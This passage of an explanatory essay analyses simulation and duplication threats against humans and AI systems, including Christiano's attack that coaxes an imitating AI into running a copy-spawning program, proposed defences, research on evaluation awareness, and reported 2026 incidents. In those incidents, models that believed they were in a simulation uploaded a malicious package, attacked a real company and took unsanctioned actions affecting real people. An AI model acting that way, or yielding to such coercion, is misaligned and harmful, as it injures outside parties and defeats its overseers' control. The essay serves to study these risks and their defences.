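A stronger principle that Weatherson thinks Elga should accept doesn't settle the matter either. Elga's principle compares predicaments that are specified down to every fact about the world. Weatherson imagines Leslie, who, like O'Leary, is locked in a car trunk and knows she will wake twice. She also knows that the half-life of a new element is between one and two nanoseconds, but she gives each exact value zero credence. Every fully specified predicament therefore gets zero credence too, so she satisfies Elga's principle even if she is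 certain, for no reason, that this is her second waking. Weatherson notes that Dr. Evil could escape Elga's brain race just by hearing about the element.

The stronger principle closes this gap by comparing broader descriptions, such as "the original" and "the duplicate". But it applies only if the two people exist in exactly the same possible worlds. The original Dave exists whether or not the AI has copied him, so the principle doesn't determine how much credence he should give to the worlds with copies.

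Adlam argues that a person's credences about who they are only encode practical goals. Suppose Dave stops asking who he is and chooses for everyone in his state. If he wants to minimise the expected total harm, he should give in when hNf × T is greater than S, where T is the harm of the punishment and S is the harm of surrender, which is the same condition as under the headcount rule. If he wants to minimise the expected average harm per person, he gets the condition under the ceiling rule. Someone who agrees with Adlam could therefore see the dispute between the two rules as a choice between caring about totals and caring about averages.

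Dave could also use a range of credences instead of a single number. Weatherson mentions Bradley Monton's suggestion that Beauty's credence in heads could be the range from 0 to 1/2, which includes both camps' answers. If Dave keeps h fixed but is completely uncertain which person he would be if the copies existed, his credence in being a copy ranges from 0 to h, so h is still the ceiling.

### Naming a bigger number

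The last two rows of the table show how a liar could exploit the headcount rule. The AI would raise Dave's credence in being a copy from 0.001 to 0.999 by changing "a million" to "a trillion", without running anything. Under the ceiling rule, the change would barely affect his credence.

This trick works only if Dave keeps h the same when the AI claims more copies. If he thinks a claim of a trillion copies is a million times less likely to be true than a claim of a million, hNf stays the same and the AI gains nothing. He has reason to lower h because hardware is limited and because a liar in the bluffing game can name any number without penalty, so the number is hardly evidence of how many copies there are.

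A careful user of the headcount rule would therefore ignore the number and estimate how many copies to expect on average, given everything known about the AI. But that average could be high even if the AI never made a threat. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that it was running a billion copies of Dave for its own purposes, the average would be a thousand, and he should already think he was probably a copy. People who find this unbelievable may prefer the ceiling rule, despite its strange predictions about coins.

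The ceiling rule doesn't protect Dave from exaggerated punishments, and describing a worse torture takes no effort either. Under both rules, he protects himself by becoming more sceptical as the threat becomes more extreme.

### Refusing to look

A threat has to reach its target, and Schelling gives many examples of people who benefit from being hard to reach. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo plans to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. Her visit gives him a reason to threaten torture. Similarly, an AI that wants copies only as a threat has no use for them until it has someone to threaten.

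Dave's employers could put a filter on the terminal that deletes threats before he reads them. Or he could read the threats but refuse to check certificates, answer questions about his past or take part in prediction tests. If the AI knew this beforehand, it would gain nothing by producing evidence, and running copies would again be a waste.

Ordinarily, free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average. Refusing it can help here because the threatener's choice depends partly on what Dave will look at. Schelling stresses that the refusal must come before the threatener commits, since it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat". If the copies are already running, Dave's refusal to look won't stop them.

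Refusing to look is also risky, because a filter strict enough to stop every threat might also stop a genuine warning. Dave could reduce this risk by keeping the terminal open but declining to verify threats, though he would still have to read them.

### A known policy of refusal

Dave could also make sure in advance that threatening him is useless. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault, which prevents staff from opening it whatever a robber threatens. Another is the compulsory secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted. The operators could require approval from several people in different places to release the AI. The AI would then have to threaten all of them, or ask Dave for something smaller that he could do alone.

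A personal resolution is weaker than a lock, because Dave may sincerely decide never to give in and then change his mind when he comes to believe that he is probably a copy. But if the AI has accurate copies of him, it can find out whether his resolution will hold. If all the copies refuse, the real Dave almost certainly will too, and the AI has no reason to send him the threat. An AI that can't predict him this well probably doesn't have accurate copies.

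If a determined refuser receives the threat, the AI may be bluffing or mistaken about him. Otherwise, he may be in a simulation the AI is running to test the threat, where his refusal helps persuade it not to threaten the real Dave. The AI would still gain nothing by punishing him afterwards, but he would have to rely on it to recognise that.

The AI might try to get around the policy by altering the copies so that they give in. It would then have no refusals to punish, and a Dave who found himself refusing would know that he wasn't one of the altered copies. A more serious danger is that the AI doesn't know about the policy, or has already committed to punishing refusals. Schelling warns that if both sides commit without noticing that the other has, both lose.

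### The brain race

Elga's brain race is a more aggressive defence. Suppose the AI has N copies of Dave and will punish any who refuse. His employers have made M defensive copies in the same state, and will inflict a harm of D on any who surrender. A selfish Dave who is certain that all these copies exist should give in only if N × T is greater than S + M × D. If the punishments are equally bad, his employers need only as many copies as the AI has.

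Dave's employers may need far fewer defensive copies if the AI's copies are doubtful. Suppose Dave is certain that one defensive copy exists, has an h of 0.001 for the AI's million copies, and thinks surrender would do little harm compared with the punishments. Under the ceiling rule, he has about one chance in a thousand of being punished if he refuses and about one in two if he surrenders, so one proven copy outweighs a million unproved ones. Under the headcount rule, the AI's million copies count as a thousand, so his employers would need about a thousand of their own.

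If the defence works, the defensive copies all refuse and nobody punishes them. His employers could also replace the punishment with a reward for refusing. But the employers would still have to create people and put them in a frightening situation. They would also face the same shortage of data and memory as the AI, and would have to show their copies the AI's messages as they arrived.

Lying would take them far fewer resources. They could tell Dave that they had a million defensive copies, with no more proof than the AI had offered. If he found the two claims equally believable, and the numbers and punishments were the same, the threats would cancel out. He would then keep the box shut because of the harm that surrender would cause.

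## When the target is a computer program

Dave's employers would struggle to make defensive copies of Dave, but they could copy the AI in minutes because it is a file they already have.

### Copying a file

The AI learns very little about Dave through the text terminal, but his employers have a complete record of everything the AI has seen. If they load the file on a second machine and replay the text, they get a copy in the same state as the original at that point in the conversation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so to keep the copy's replies identical, the employers would also have to reuse the same random numbers and avoid rounding differences.

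Each extra copy requires one more run. Suppose the AI has 100 billion parameters and each copy writes a 1,000-token reply, at two operations per parameter per token. A million replies then take 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which the eight-GPU server can do in about seven hours at full speed. The copies can all share one set of parameters, which fits in the server's memory, unlike an emulation of Dave.

Anyone with the original file can check a copy by comparing the two files' fingerprints. A cryptographic certificate can then link a run to that fingerprint, which removes most of the doubt about whether the program being run is a copy of the target. The main obstacle for an outsider is getting the file. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but developers keep the parameters of many of their best models secret.

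Doubt about whether software can have experiences also matters less. Unlike Dave, a program can't rule out being a copy by arguing that software feels nothing, because the original is software too. If the copies run on the same kind of hardware as the original, either all of the programs have experiences or none of them do.

A program may not care about experiences. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines a future human civilisation that simulates AIs seizing control of the Earth and gives ten real planets to each AI that leaves humanity alone. An AI that only wants to make paperclips loses one planet by sparing the Earth if it isn't simulated, and gains ten if it is. It therefore does better by sparing humanity if it thinks the probability that it is simulated is above 1/11, whether or not it feels anything. Matolcsi rejects threatening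 simulated AIs with torture, but a threatener could use the same reasoning with any outcome the program wanted to avoid.

### Christiano's attack on an imitator

In Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an attack that works without punishment. A program called A manages a user's computer by predicting what the user would do and doing the same. For a random 1% of tasks, a human makes the decision instead. A seems safe, because it shouldn't do anything the user wouldn't do.

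One day A receives a message urging it to run a program called P. The message makes four claims:

1. P starts N copies of A, each in exactly A's current state.
2. Whenever a human would make a decision for one of these copies, a program called X makes it instead.
3. X responds to this message by running P.
4. There is a small chance, ε, that a similar attack has already compromised A's computer, in which case P is already running.

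A human would discard the message, while X would run P. So A has to estimate whether it is one of the copies to predict what its "human" would do.

Let p be the chance that A runs P. The chance that copies exist is then q = ε + p − εp. Under the headcount rule, A's credence in being a copy is qN/(qN + 1), and under the ceiling rule it is qN/(N + 1). Because A imitates whatever it predicts, p must equal that credence. The table gives the values of p that satisfy this condition.

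| How A reasons | If ε is zero | If ε is one in a million and N is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount rule | 0 or almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Ceiling rule | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ignores simulations | 0 | 0 |

The ceiling rule protects A less than it protects Dave, because A's own willingness to run P makes copies more likely. A might start with a credence of one in a million that it is a copy, which gives it a small chance of running P. That chance raises q, which raises A's credence again, and the credence keeps rising until it settles at 0.99. The message's fourth claim starts this process. Without that claim, A could consistently give itself no chance of running P.

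Christiano writes that A has the same vulnerability as Dr. Evil. Both attackers work through copies, but Dr. Evil's attacker controls whether a copy suffers, while A's controls what counts as a correct prediction. Distant attackers who knew enough about A's state could run the copies on other computers, as could a future civilisation.

### Proposed defences

One of Christiano's suggestions is to train A to assume that it is the original. Its developers could run many copies on other machines during training and later delete them, so that A learned to predict events on one "real" computer. But A might instead learn to predict whatever experiences would escape deletion, which an attacker could manipulate. An attacker could also simulate the entire training process, including the "real" computer.

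Another suggestion is to define A's task by a program that reproduces the user's judgement, so that the right answer no longer depends on who A is communicating with. If that program took too much computing to run often, A would have to predict its answers, and might suspect that a simulator had altered its code.

Developers could also limit the damage from mistakes. If a million systems received the message at once and each had a 1% chance of consulting a human, about 10,000 would get a correction, which they could share with the rest. But before the correction reached them, some systems might do something that changed their own later behaviour.

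A watchdog program could also call the user whenever it saw more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would consider an action a critical failure. It could still call when it was almost certain that it was simulated, as long as it kept a little credence that it wasn't. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a similarly cautious imitator. It keeps many models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any model it takes seriously assigns. It asks the human with the remaining probability. If one model always discards Christiano's message and another always runs P, both actions get zero probability, so the imitator always asks. In a toy example, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. This works against Christiano's attack only if the imitator still takes seriously the model in which it isn't simulated.

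Christiano is most hopeful about understanding how A reasons. Developers could then build a system that knew it might have simulated copies but didn't let that change its behaviour, just as the human it imitates doesn't wonder who is really asking. He thinks the problem is probably not a deal-breaker and expects weaker systems to show signs of it long before it could cause a catastrophe.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, by Yudkowsky, describes a more general attack, in which a distant superintelligence runs so many copies of an AI that a simulation becomes the likeliest explanation of what the AI observes. In the comments, Christiano says that an AI has failed to learn if it stays convinced that it is simulated after a hundred predictions based on that belief have turned out wrong. A reply points out that if a million copies really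 exist, the belief may be true, so a method that removes only false beliefs won't help. The reply adds that an AI able to see through a bluff would give the superintelligence a reason to actually run the copies, and that simulating an early AI would take very little of its computing power.

### Faking the surroundings

An exact copy of a program can notice anything the original could, so the threatener has to make the copy's surroundings convincing. This is easy if the program sees only text, since the threatener can supply the same text. It is much harder if the program can use other computers, browse the internet and run experiments.

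Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue in an online supplement to their book on AI risk that an AI would have many ways to tell that it was not in a simulation. For example, an AI with access to a large data centre could use it to factor a huge number, then multiply the factors to check the answer. A simulator would need enough real computing power to find those factors. The simulator could instead alter the AI's internal state to give it a false memory of a successful check, but then the copy would no longer be exact. It would also have to keep the lie consistent with everything the AI later did with the factors.

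Matolcsi accepts that people today could not fool an AI capable of taking over the world, but he argues that a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could. If necessary, it could let life evolve on real planets and build AI. A threat from such a civilisation would be more plausible than one from Dave's employers, though the AI would have to guess that the civilisation would exist and would care what the AI did.

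### Telling tests from real use

Researchers have measured a related ability, called evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

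Li and colleagues asked the question directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models detect without prompting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tracking how often a model mentions being in a test, but cautions that a lack of such mentions doesn't show the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open-weight models separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

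These scores are weak evidence of whether a program could recognise that it was a copy. Test questions often look contrived, whereas a threatener can replay a real conversation word for word. No model could score above 0.5 if the text were identical and it had no other evidence. But the threat itself might look contrived, and a program that received it might well conclude that its developers were testing it. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a high-stakes task can give a model good reason to suspect a test, because people rarely give models such tasks in real use.

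### The 2026 incidents

Several models made the opposite mistake in 2026, treating the real world as a simulation. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which models had to break into a fictional target's computers and find hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it.

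Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, even after finding many real websites. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate instances of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It read 31% of the evidence as real at the time, compared with 66% when a separate instance saw each piece alone.

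Anthropic investigated by restarting models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. The models could be the same as before, but in longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the outside computers' responses, which couldn't perfectly reproduce the original surroundings. At one decision point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger signs. When the output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

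Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards "simulated" when they are unsure because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That could be a reasonable starting point. If 999 of every 1,000 runs were simulated, a model should start with odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation. But three independent signs, each ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, should bring it to about even odds. Mythos 5 instead treated signs of reality as proof that the simulation was elaborate. So an AI may have many ways to tell that it isn't simulated and still conclude that it is.

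The models may not have believed what they wrote. Anthropic's analysis of their internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, and the goal of finishing the task may have shaped its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were being tested.

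None of these incidents involved a duplication threat, since nobody told the models that copies of them were running or that anyone would punish a refusal. The models were mistaken about the network around them, not about which of several copies they were. Mythos 5 also used the idea of a simulation to justify carrying on, because it thought its actions would harm nobody real. A threatener would need the target to conclude instead that it might be simulated and that its choice would still have consequences for it.
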